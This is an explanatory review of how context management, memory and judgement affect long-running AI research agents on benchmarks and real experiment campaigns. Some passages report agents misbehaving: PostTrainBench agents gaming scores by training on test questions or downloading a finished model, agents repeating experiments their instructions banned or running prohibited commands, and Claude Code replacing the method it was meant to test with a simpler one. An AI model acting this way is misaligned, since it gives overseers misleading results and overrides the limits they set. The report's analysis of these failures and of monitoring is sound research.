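The largest reported effect of context management in a frontier model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own context management.

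Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, so the full results are a better guide.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward the notes a model writes but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it was 3.66 times faster with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens.

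OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version had a limit of 175,000 tokens, which is about the same length here because the games consist mostly of grids in which each character is one token.

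This account fits Astra's results. With the standard harness, Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort, as one would expect if the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move. With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score.

These gains came mainly from losing less information, so they are not evidence of context rot. Both changes gave the model more of its own past, because keeping the reasoning adds text to the context and compaction replaced a method that threw old messages away. OpenAI suggests that a fuller window can slightly impair performance, but does not report a separate score for either change. The company also trains its models with their reasoning kept, so the official harness tested them under conditions they had not been trained for.

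The harness explains only part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and human testers. With both settings on, the model still scored below the human average, which OpenAI estimates at 48%.

Files can serve some of the same purposes. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official 30.16%. That harness also let the model run commands and search files, so the gain is not due to context management alone. ARC Prize watched Astra use similar tools in a third harness, PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict where the guards would move. A fourth program compared those predictions with what happened. Notes in this form are much safer than a written summary, because the agent finds out quickly when they are wrong. However, the rules of these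 games never change, and few research findings are as easy to turn into a program that tests itself.

### What newer models change

Newer models rely less on a short history to find information in it. Willison reports that on OpenAI's own test with eight similar requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. If Astra can use long histories as well as it can search them, the main remaining reasons to shorten them are cost and the size of the context window. A harness built for an older model could then do harm by summarising too early.

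Astra lost more than a third of its ARC-AGI-3 score at maximum effort when the harness discarded its reasoning, and better retrieval cannot recover discarded text. Breunig expects managing context to remain difficult because people struggle to give clear and consistent instructions even to one another, and because new model abilities create new problems for those who build harnesses.

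## Research tasks with a measurable result

If context rot limits long runs, extra hours should help an agent less than they help a person. An early test of this was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR published in 2024. Each problem returns a score. METR designed the problems so that most human experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Agents scored higher than the experts with a two-hour budget but lower with longer budgets.

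Context rot would produce this result, but it isn't the only possible explanation. An agent can read a code base in minutes and try the obvious improvements straight away, while a person may need most of the two hours to get started. If the agent then has no better ideas, the person will overtake it even if the agent remembers everything it did.

Agents are no longer limited to eight hours on tasks like these. The best models had 50% horizons of around 16 hours by the time they outgrew METR's previous task suite. But a horizon doesn't show why the remaining runs fail, so researchers have to read the logs to find out.

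### Rediscovering a published finding

*FIRE-Bench* (Zhen Wang, Fan Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents research questions that published papers have already answered. The core set has 30 questions about the behaviour of language models. One, from *Lost in the Middle*, is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in its input. The agent gets the question, the data and the measure to use, but must design and run the experiments and draw its own conclusion.

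A language model then splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's findings into single claims and compares them. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall (R) is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
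| Codex with GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The same agent's scores also varied widely between runs. On one question, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

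Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage of the work where the error first arose. A language model proposed the cause and the researchers checked it. Their categories include an "endless loop", in which the agent keeps trying to conclude or launches needless extra experiments; "premature termination", in which it writes a plan or the code and stops without running anything; and "laziness", in which it tests only a handful of samples. For all four agents, most errors came from planning the research or interpreting the results, rather than from these three categories, faulty code or system errors.

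This method may undercount loops because it classifies each run by its first error. If an agent chose a bad design and later got stuck, the run would count as bad planning. Even so, context rot is unlikely to explain the planning mistakes, since most runs finished within an hour and agents usually plan near the start, before much history has built up.

The agents did best when the procedure was fairly obvious, as with *Lost in the Middle*, where the top score was 91.7. They did badly when they had to design a control. In one task, they had to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single race label and compared the predictions. Wang and colleagues report that all the agents skipped the removal step, and none averaged more than 34.2.

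That description doesn't fit every run. The paper's appendix reproduces the summary of a run in which the agent did remove racial and ethnic cues before adding a label. The agent found no significant difference, contradicting the original finding, but it had usable answers to only 182 of its 500 prompts. So at least one failure on this question may have come from too little data rather than a missing control.

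### When more hours stop helping

FIRE-Bench runs are too short to provide much evidence about long histories. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents up to 24 hours. They took five papers from 2025 conferences, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked the agent to invent a method that beat the best earlier one (the baseline). The tasks are divided into 39 sub-tasks and need only one GPU, the type of chip used to train models. An agent using GPT-5 had three attempts at each task, each with 12 hours and $10 of model usage.

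The agent beat the baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt was on a method for explaining a model's predictions about time series, and Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it also beat the original paper's solution. But the agent beat the baseline on only one of the task's two measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.448. On the other, it scored 0.525 against 0.573. The reported improvement of 11.5% matches the average of the 31% gain on the first measure and the 8% loss on the second.

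Most of the progress came early, and scores levelled off after about nine hours. After that point, the agent spent much of its budget on retries, debugging and rerunning similar experiments. Garikaparthi and colleagues say this plateau is consistent with the agent losing track of its work as context builds up. They gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but most of these runs still made no progress. They also list hard limits imposed by context length among the causes of failure.

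The levelling off is weak evidence for context rot, because the best score flattens in almost any search once the easy improvements are gone. A better test would be to restart the agent after nine hours with its best code and a short list of results, and compare it with an agent that kept its full history.

Other failures in the logs look more like poor judgement. In one variant, the agent could run several training jobs at once and check on them. It launched three, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all of them after 52 minutes. It scored zero on that task. In another run, the agent sent more than 55 messages while monitoring a stalled training job whose log kept showing the same line. Those repeated checks were loops by the definition in *DeLoop*, but blocking them would not have helped much, because the agent already had evidence that something was wrong and failed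 to recognise it.

The agents also kept proposing the same method in separate runs. One task was to teach a model new categories without it forgetting old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier categories. Each run starts with an empty history, so an overloaded context can't explain the similarity. Garikaparthi and colleagues think agents settle on one approach early, often because of the baseline code they can see, and then make small changes to it.

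The researchers gave the agent a short description of the original paper's method to test whether finding ideas was its main problem. The agent still didn't beat the baselines, and they concluded that carrying out an idea is harder for it than finding one. In one run with this description, the agent understood that the method generates artificial training examples, but the generator it built never produced any.

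The hints may have helped more than this suggests. Agents' scores averaged 0.53 of the original paper's result with hints and 0.39 without. On a task about splitting materials-science text into tokens, the scores were 0.83 with hints and 0.17 without. But each task had only one hinted run, and unhinted runs of the same task varied widely.

Garikaparthi and colleagues found much the same bottlenecks with Codex and Claude Code, although they judged both harnesses better than their own at managing context and using tools. With 24 hours and $20, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62 and completed 62.6% of the sub-tasks, while Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24 and completed 43.2%.

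### Stopping with hours left

Some agents never build up a history long enough that it could hurt their performance. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to improve a small base model, which can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. The agent finds or creates training data, chooses a training method and tests the result. In the original tests, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained as assistants. Those developers usually had far more time and computing power.

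More recent agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The table shows three of the seven tests included in its averages.

| Who trained the model | Tool calling (%) | School mathematics (%) | Open-ended chat (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 | 27.5 |
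| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 47.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 93.5 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| The model's developer | 84.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, and beat that version at tool calling, a test with clear right answers. It did much worse on open-ended chat, where quality is harder to define.

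PostTrainBench's leaderboard has two entries for GPT-5.5, one in which the model worked alone and one in which a person told it to continue each time it stopped before the ten-hour limit. A written reply ends the model's turn in Codex, so if GPT-5.5 writes up its results after three hours, the other seven go unused unless someone sends another message.

The model probably didn't stop because its context window was full, since Codex compacts long histories automatically and the model could carry on when prompted. It may have judged its result good enough, or treated a finished write-up as the end of the job. It may also have rushed because its history was long, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The fact that it could continue when prompted doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

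Several groups have improved scores on PostTrainBench by giving the agent more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes three such systems. DataMaster keeps a tree of the data choices the agent has tried and a separate memory of what it learned from them. AutoTrainess divides the work into fixed procedures for planning, training, testing and logging. ANDES uses reports on the model's weaknesses to decide which data to create next. All three keep information outside the agent's history or make it easier to find, but they also change how the agent searches for improvements, so their gains don't show how much forgetting had lowered scores.

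When a task has a clear score, agents can also cheat to raise it. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished assistant model instead of training one.

### An outside check on stopping

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an automated way to tell an agent to continue. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. Left alone, it tended to try one idea, settle on the first result that looked defensible and write its report.

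The researchers therefore added a separate program, the monitor, to oversee the agent. When the agent finishes an evaluation or tries to stop, the monitor waits until the result files are complete and sends a short summary to a second language model, the judge. The judge assesses whether the agent has met the terms of the task and whether its proposed change does more good than harm. The monitor can then leave the agent alone, send it a correction or reopen the run. Only the monitor can mark a run as finished.

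The monitor prevented early stops in two logged runs. In one, it rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped, but the original model was still the best answer. In the other, it kept the agent from stopping at a change whose improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

More search didn't produce a better answer, partly because the agent lacked information it needed. The fire model predicted too much burning in several regions where fires are rare. Lowering predictions everywhere fixes those regions but makes the model worse in boreal forests, which do burn. To tell the two kinds of region apart, the agent could use only a fixed set of inputs, such as dryness and rainfall, which leave out causes such as lightning, wind and fires started by people.

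The score could also lead the agent to the wrong answer. In one run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea:

| Version | Overall score | Change in boreal regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The judge rejected the stronger version and accepted the gentler one. The stronger version's overall score was better by only 0.0007, which is well within the noise, while its damage to boreal regions was too large to be noise. An agent that looked only at the overall score would still choose the stronger version.

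Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent is poorly suited to make this decision because it is trying to raise the misleading score. Their evidence is mainly one complete run, supported by others that didn't all finish cleanly. One of their strongest results also came from an agent with no monitor. The method does show that early stopping can be fixed from outside the agent without shortening its history. The value of the additional hours depends on the data and the agent's ideas.

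### OpenAI's own research tasks

Benchmarks use prepared tasks, but *Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, reports how agents perform on tasks given to them by OpenAI's own researchers. From March to October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The half-life model's prediction of 21% for the longer tasks in October is too low. Its prediction for March is also too low. Assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours, the model predicts 0.23², or 5%, but the reported figure is 13%.

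The choice of three and six hours doesn't explain the gap. A constant failure rate would give October's 35% only if the longer tasks averaged about 4 hours 3 minutes, almost the shortest length in their group. Fitting Ord's Weibull curve instead gives a k of about 0.47 for March and 0.44 for October. Success therefore falls even more slowly with length than on METR's tasks, where k is typically about 0.6.

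This is weak evidence that agents stay reliable as they work, because the longer tasks probably differ from the shorter ones in more than length. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they probably hand over a six-hour task only when they expect the agent to manage it. Some long tasks are also easy. Monitoring a training run can take a person all day without being difficult, and agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, compared with 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the longer group contains more work like monitoring, that would raise its success rate and could hide a decline in reliability.

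Task selection also affects the trend over time. Infobae (2026), in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This could bias the figures in either direction, because researchers learn what agents are good at, which raises the success rate, but also give better models harder work, which lowers it.

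OpenAI also measures its own success and has a commercial interest in the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, published on 6 September, explains how it counted successes from January to July. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are likely to include a lot of exploratory research, where success is hard to define, so leaving them out probably makes the agents look better.

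That report also says that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, but it doesn't say why. Reminding an agent of a forgotten requirement would suggest context rot, while telling it to drop a bad idea would suggest poor judgement.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement, software quality, experiment planning and reliability as the remaining weaknesses, and adds that apparently finished work can contain serious mistakes. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

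Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like OpenAI's show how far benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, compared with 16 hours or more on METR's tasks. Some gap is expected because real work is messier, but the two measures of human time may also differ. METR's testers start with little background knowledge, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows the project. The same task would then count as much longer on METR's scale.

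The agents have probably sped up research considerably despite these failures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's investigation of how much AI is accelerating work at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. This is strong evidence that agents are useful to a laboratory, but weaker evidence that they can work alone for long periods, because people there can choose the tasks and check the results.

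### Why a score reduces the need for a long history

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* observes that agents now make progress on research tasks when success is easy to verify. One reason is that an agent that gets a score for each experiment can keep nearly everything it needs in a short list. Suppose each experiment takes 20 steps and each step adds 680 tokens, as in the estimate for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Fifty experiments would then produce 680,000 tokens of history. A list that records each experiment's change and score in one 40-token line would take 2,000 tokens.

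Short trials help in a similar way. If an experiment takes five minutes, the agent gets the result while its reason for running the experiment is still recent in its context, and a bad idea wastes little time. When a job runs for hours, the agent has to wait and check on it, and at this stage the ResearchGym agents cancelled jobs too soon or watched one that had stalled. A harness can also start each short trial in a fresh session, so that mistakes in one don't influence the next.

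Independent parallel runs go further, because no run needs to know anything about the others. If each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In ResearchGym, one run in 15 succeeded overall. At that rate, at least one of ten independent runs would succeed about half the time, though the actual chance would differ between tasks. Even three attempts made a large difference. The average run scored 0.39 of the original paper's result, while the best of three averaged 0.76. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

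The formula assumes that the runs fail for unrelated reasons. Runs that all try the same kind of method, as more than 20 did in ResearchGym, tend to fail together, so adding more helps little. A single agent that coordinates many jobs also loses some of the benefit, because it has to track them all in one history.

Someone also has to choose the best run, and that choice is only as reliable as the score. With many runs, the highest score will often belong to one that was lucky or that exploited a weakness in the test. Scoring the top few again on new data would catch the lucky ones. It would not have caught the stronger fire model, whose damage to boreal regions was real but barely affected the overall score.

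## Experiment campaigns that retest failed ideas

An agent that runs experiments for weeks has to rely on a written record of what it has tried. In the two longest campaigns described here, known retests of failed ideas made up only about 5% of the experiments. If forgetting is a main limit on this kind of work, that share should be large. In the best-documented retest, the earlier failure was on record, and the agent argued that conditions had changed.

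### How often agents retest

AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a language model edit a training program, run it for five minutes and keep the change if the score improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks of a much more expensive version at Amazon, in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of the company's book recommendations.

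System A represents each book as a list of numbers and recommends the six books whose numbers are closest. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often those six include the customer's next purchase. System B sorts books into nested groups, and its main score measures how similar the books in each group are.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | over 60, in 6 runs | over 150, in 15 runs |
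| Time per experiment | 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs | 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU |
| What the agent can change | the whole training program | settings and model design |
| Agents | three | one |
| Memory between runs | a file in shared storage | a file that a person maintains |

In System A, Claude Sonnet 4.6 designs the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6 fills two supporting roles. The harness provides Sonnet with summaries of the latest experiments, the best training program so far, and a file called `program.md` with instructions and earlier findings.

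Both systems retested ideas that had failed, which Chandran and colleagues call agent memory decay. In System B, training for 100 epochs (100 passes through the data) made the model overfit, or fit its training data too closely to work well on new data. The agent's instructions included this result and a rule against trying it again, but the agent tested 100 epochs at least six times over several runs.

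System A ran about five experiments on configurations already recorded as failures. In one run, its agent, Sonnet, reintroduced a prohibited file operation six times in four iterations, before any training had finished. Sonnet may have done this because it never received a usable warning, not because it forgot one. At that stage, a separate agent called the Reviewer described the faults in each program for Sonnet to correct, and during the same campaign the Reviewer returned malformed output 14 times in a row.

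The retests therefore took up about 8% of System A's experiments (5 of 60) and 4% of System B's (6 of 150), or 5% overall. Since one experiment in System A costs about 760 times as much as one in System B, the share of the total cost is

(5 × 760 + 6) / (60 × 760 + 150) ≈ 8%.

These figures are approximate, and the count for System B covers only one repeated idea.

The second campaign gives a similar figure. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent redesign an image-recognition model for about ten weeks, using 2,400 GPU-hours. The model was an unusual transformer whose attention relates channels (the features it computes from an image) instead of image positions. To test each hypothesis, the agent changed one thing, trained the model, logged the result and kept the change only if accuracy improved.

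The published record lists 111 hypotheses. Six appear from their titles to repeat an idea the agent had already discarded on the same image dataset. The first four repeats used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten categories, and the last two used CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

| Repeated idea | Effect on accuracy, first test (points) | Effect, second test (points) | Changes accepted in between |
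|---|---|---|---|
| More attention heads | −1.13 | −0.36 | 21 |
| A different image-patch layer in all stages | −0.64 | −0.30 | 6 |
| More layers in the first stage | −0.56 | −0.31 | 6 |
| More weight on extra training signals | −0.06 | −0.11 | 1 |
| Attention within groups of channels | −0.03 | −0.20 | 8 |
| Larger attention filters in the third stage | −0.34 | −0.57 | 4 |

All six ideas failed again, but the rest of the model had changed between tests, so these were not exact repeats.

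### Failures that cost more

At Amazon, technical faults wasted more experiments than retests did. Faults affected 18% of System A's experiments. In System B's worst run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program could not finish within its ten-minute limit. These failures occurred one after another until a person intervened, and they wasted as many experiments as all the counted retests in both systems. Because each failure was still recent when the next experiment ran, poor use of feedback explains the repetition better than forgetting does.

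About 65% of System B's experiments were productive, and roughly 50 were not. Only about six of those 50 were the tests of 100 epochs. The agent also spent ten experiments in a row on an extra training objective that barely helped, and five on variations that changed the score by no more than 0.008. It could raise the score by creating more groups, but this left many books in groups of one. None of the 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria for useful groups.

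Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also got stuck making small changes. Its first change, adding a standard processing layer to each attention block, produced 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. Later, only six of 29 consecutive hypotheses helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. They did both at once, so the effect of each is unclear.

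Whenever a bold idea failed, the agent made only cautious proposals for several turns, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It returned to bold ideas only when the researchers prompted it. Forgetting does not easily explain this, because the failure seems to have influenced the agent too much. Near the end of the campaign, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation on the current one.

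Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the preference for small changes to their rule of keeping only improvements. Under that rule, an agent can't return to an earlier design or combine two changes that fail separately but might work together. They attribute the caution after failures to the model. Their evidence comes from one run, so it can't establish how much the rule and the model each contributed.

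Early in the campaign, the agent also sometimes ended its turn after submitting a training job, without waiting for the result. The researchers solved this by telling it to always end its turn there and having a script prompt it again when the job was done.

Memory played a similarly small part in the failures described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which reports on four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper. Six agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and assessed the work, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text.

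| Project | Outcome | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between unfamiliar agents | Failed while running experiments | Simplified the method; fell back on habits from training data |
| Planning in an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | Simplified the method; poor experimental design |
| A new training objective for a model of an environment | Failed at evaluation | Simplified the method; fell back on habits from training data |
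| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training | Paper accepted | Fell back on habits from training data; memory and context |

Memory problems were among the main failures of only one project, the one that succeeded. Its paper, which reported a negative result about a detection method, was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems.

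Trehan and Chopra describe more general memory problems. The coding agent made up settings instead of reading them from the plan, and it misremembered how functions from early in the project worked. When writing, it relied on recent files and neglected the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

In all three failed projects, the agent switched to something simpler than the proposed method when it ran into difficulty. In the planning project, training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the search method that the project was meant to test with a standard one. It described the replacement as more efficient, so it evidently knew that it was changing the plan. Trehan and Chopra observed these failures but did not measure how often each occurred, so their list isn't evidence of how much memory mattered overall.

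### Second opinions and shared records

Chandran and colleagues replaced the Reviewer with a Code Fixer, which corrects programs itself before they run. On first use, it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left an eight-GPU job running on a single GPU for more than ten hours. Since then, the team has lost no experiments to miscommunication between agents.

They also added a Criticizer, which suggests a new direction in a few sentences when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five experiments. One suggestion to the agent was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

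| System A at each stage | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Manual tuning (four weeks of an engineer's time) | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing settings only | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the program | 4.17% |
| With the Code Fixer | 5.48% |
| With the Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% |

Each stage could build on discoveries from earlier ones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one agent. The last score is the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the score from manual tuning.

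There is much less evidence that better records help. Chandran and colleagues say that keeping `program.md` between runs made retests less frequent, but they give no count from before the change. Safdar and Saadeldin's log grew too long for their agent to use well, so they had the agent write a compact summary of its findings and read it along with the full log at the start of each session. They report that later proposals were more coherent, but they did not measure the improvement. The share of hypotheses accepted fell from 32% in the phase that introduced the summary to 12% in the next. That next phase used ImageNet, a much harder set of images, so the fall doesn't show that the summary failed.

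Kosmos, a system for analysing scientific data, relies much more heavily on a shared record. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run launches about 200 agents, which together write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers in up to 12 hours. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten analyses or literature searches and adds summaries of the results to a structured database. It then uses the database to choose the next tasks, so no single agent needs the whole history.

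Scientists who worked with Kosmos said the number of valuable findings grew steadily over 20 cycles. But their estimate of how long the same work would have taken them only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. By that measure, the first quarter of the run produced about half the value. Repeated work could cause such a slowdown, but so could running out of easy findings. Mitchener and colleagues did not count repeated analyses or test Kosmos without its database, so their results don't show whether the database prevents retests.

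Like an agent's own notes, a shared record can pass mistakes on to later work. Expert reviewers checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis (47 of 55) and 82.1% for literature (23 of 28), but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the results (11 of 19, a small sample).

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) separately checked three Kosmos findings about radiation biology against what randomly chosen genes would produce, and only one held up well.

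- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. In the four available cell lines, the relationship ran weakly in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong.
- Kosmos named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. One was no better than a typical random gene, but only 0.39% of random genes matched the other, CDO1.
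- A set of 12 genes predicted the return of prostate cancer better than most random sets by one measure, but not by another.

Nusrat and Nusrat judge CDO1 well supported, the 12-gene set uncertain and the DNA-repair idea false. They checked the quality of the conclusions, not the shared memory. The developer, Edison Scientific, now calls the older design "Legacy Kosmos" and says that in 2026 models became good enough at writing code to work without that design's specialised tools. These results may therefore not apply to the company's current system.

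### Missing, ignored or overruled

An agent may retest an idea because it has no record of the failure, because it ignores the record, or because it knows about the failure but argues that conditions have changed. Better memory would help in the first case but do little in the last.

Missing records could explain some of System A's five lost experiments. Its agent saw only recent summaries, so an older failure was visible only if it was also in `program.md`. Chandran and colleagues don't report how many of the five failures were still in the model's input. During the CIFAR-100 phase, Safdar and Saadeldin began requiring the agent to read the full log, according to their list of interventions. Four of the six repeats came before that, so the agent may have missed the earlier entries.

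The tests of 100 epochs differ because the instructions contained both the result and the ban. According to Chandran and colleagues, the agents justified retests by claiming that "this time the context is different". An agent that gives this reason must know the idea was tested before, so the best-documented retests look like poor judgement about known evidence rather than failures to find it.

However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice. The model may have chosen a setting because it is common and produced the justification afterwards. Chandran and colleagues also don't print the reason given for each test, so the model could have given no argument for some of the six.

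Trehan and Chopra describe a clearer case of an agent ignoring instructions. In the project on cooperation, the agent kept installing an outdated software library for the card game Hanabi, despite repeated failures and instructions to use another. When an unrelated error occurred, the agent wrongly concluded that the correct library was the cause and switched back to the outdated one. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the model's training data, in which the old library is presumably more common. The agent also misread the error, and a longer memory would not have prevented that mistake.

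The harness can enforce some bans. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tried to train models on a shared login computer, which the instructions prohibited, so they added a script that rejected any such command. A similar script could reject commands to train for 100 epochs but, like a strict blocker of repeated tool calls, it would also reject them when there was a good reason to try again.

### When a retest is sound

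Retesting a failed idea makes sense if something relevant to the failure has changed. Safdar and Saadeldin's campaign retested mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images. On CIFAR-10, turning off mixup and a related technique raised accuracy by 0.68 points, and a later test of mild mixup lowered accuracy by 0.27 points. With a larger model on CIFAR-100, mild mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Label smoothing, which discourages a model from being too certain, also went from harmful to helpful.

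The agent kept its old settings for the new images and did not reconsider them until the researchers told it to. It had retested several ideas when little had changed, but did not recognise by itself when a retest was most needed.

The same reasoning makes the ban on 100 epochs less clear-cut. Overfitting depends partly on the amount of training data, and System B moved to a larger dataset during the campaign and later changed its input data. Retesting once after each change would have been reasonable, even though all the tests failed. Chandran and colleagues retested their successful design choices on the larger dataset before adopting them.

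A retest is also sound when the first result was inconclusive. An experiment that crashes says nothing about the idea behind it. Small differences in score don't say much either. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 95% accuracy the standard error of a score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

Of the 40 ideas that the agent discarded on CIFAR-10, 17 scored within 0.2 points of the best design at the time, and one of those lost by 0.01 points, or a single image. Many of these results were effectively ties. Repeating the most promising ones with different random starting points would have been better science than treating them as settled.

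A doubtful retest takes less than an hour on one GPU in System B, but it can occupy several GPUs for 19 hours in System A. An agent therefore needs a much stronger reason to repeat an experiment in System A. However, Chandran and colleagues found that the agent did not weigh the likely benefit of an experiment against the GPU time it would take.

To decide whether to retest an idea, an agent needs to know by how much it failed and under what conditions. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the dataset, model size and training setup with every accepted finding, and rechecking the most important findings when one of these changes. If the record also covered failures, a harness could require the agent to name a relevant change before repeating an experiment, then check that the change had happened. This rule would have allowed the test of mixup on CIFAR-100 and stopped repeated tests of 100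 epochs on the same data.
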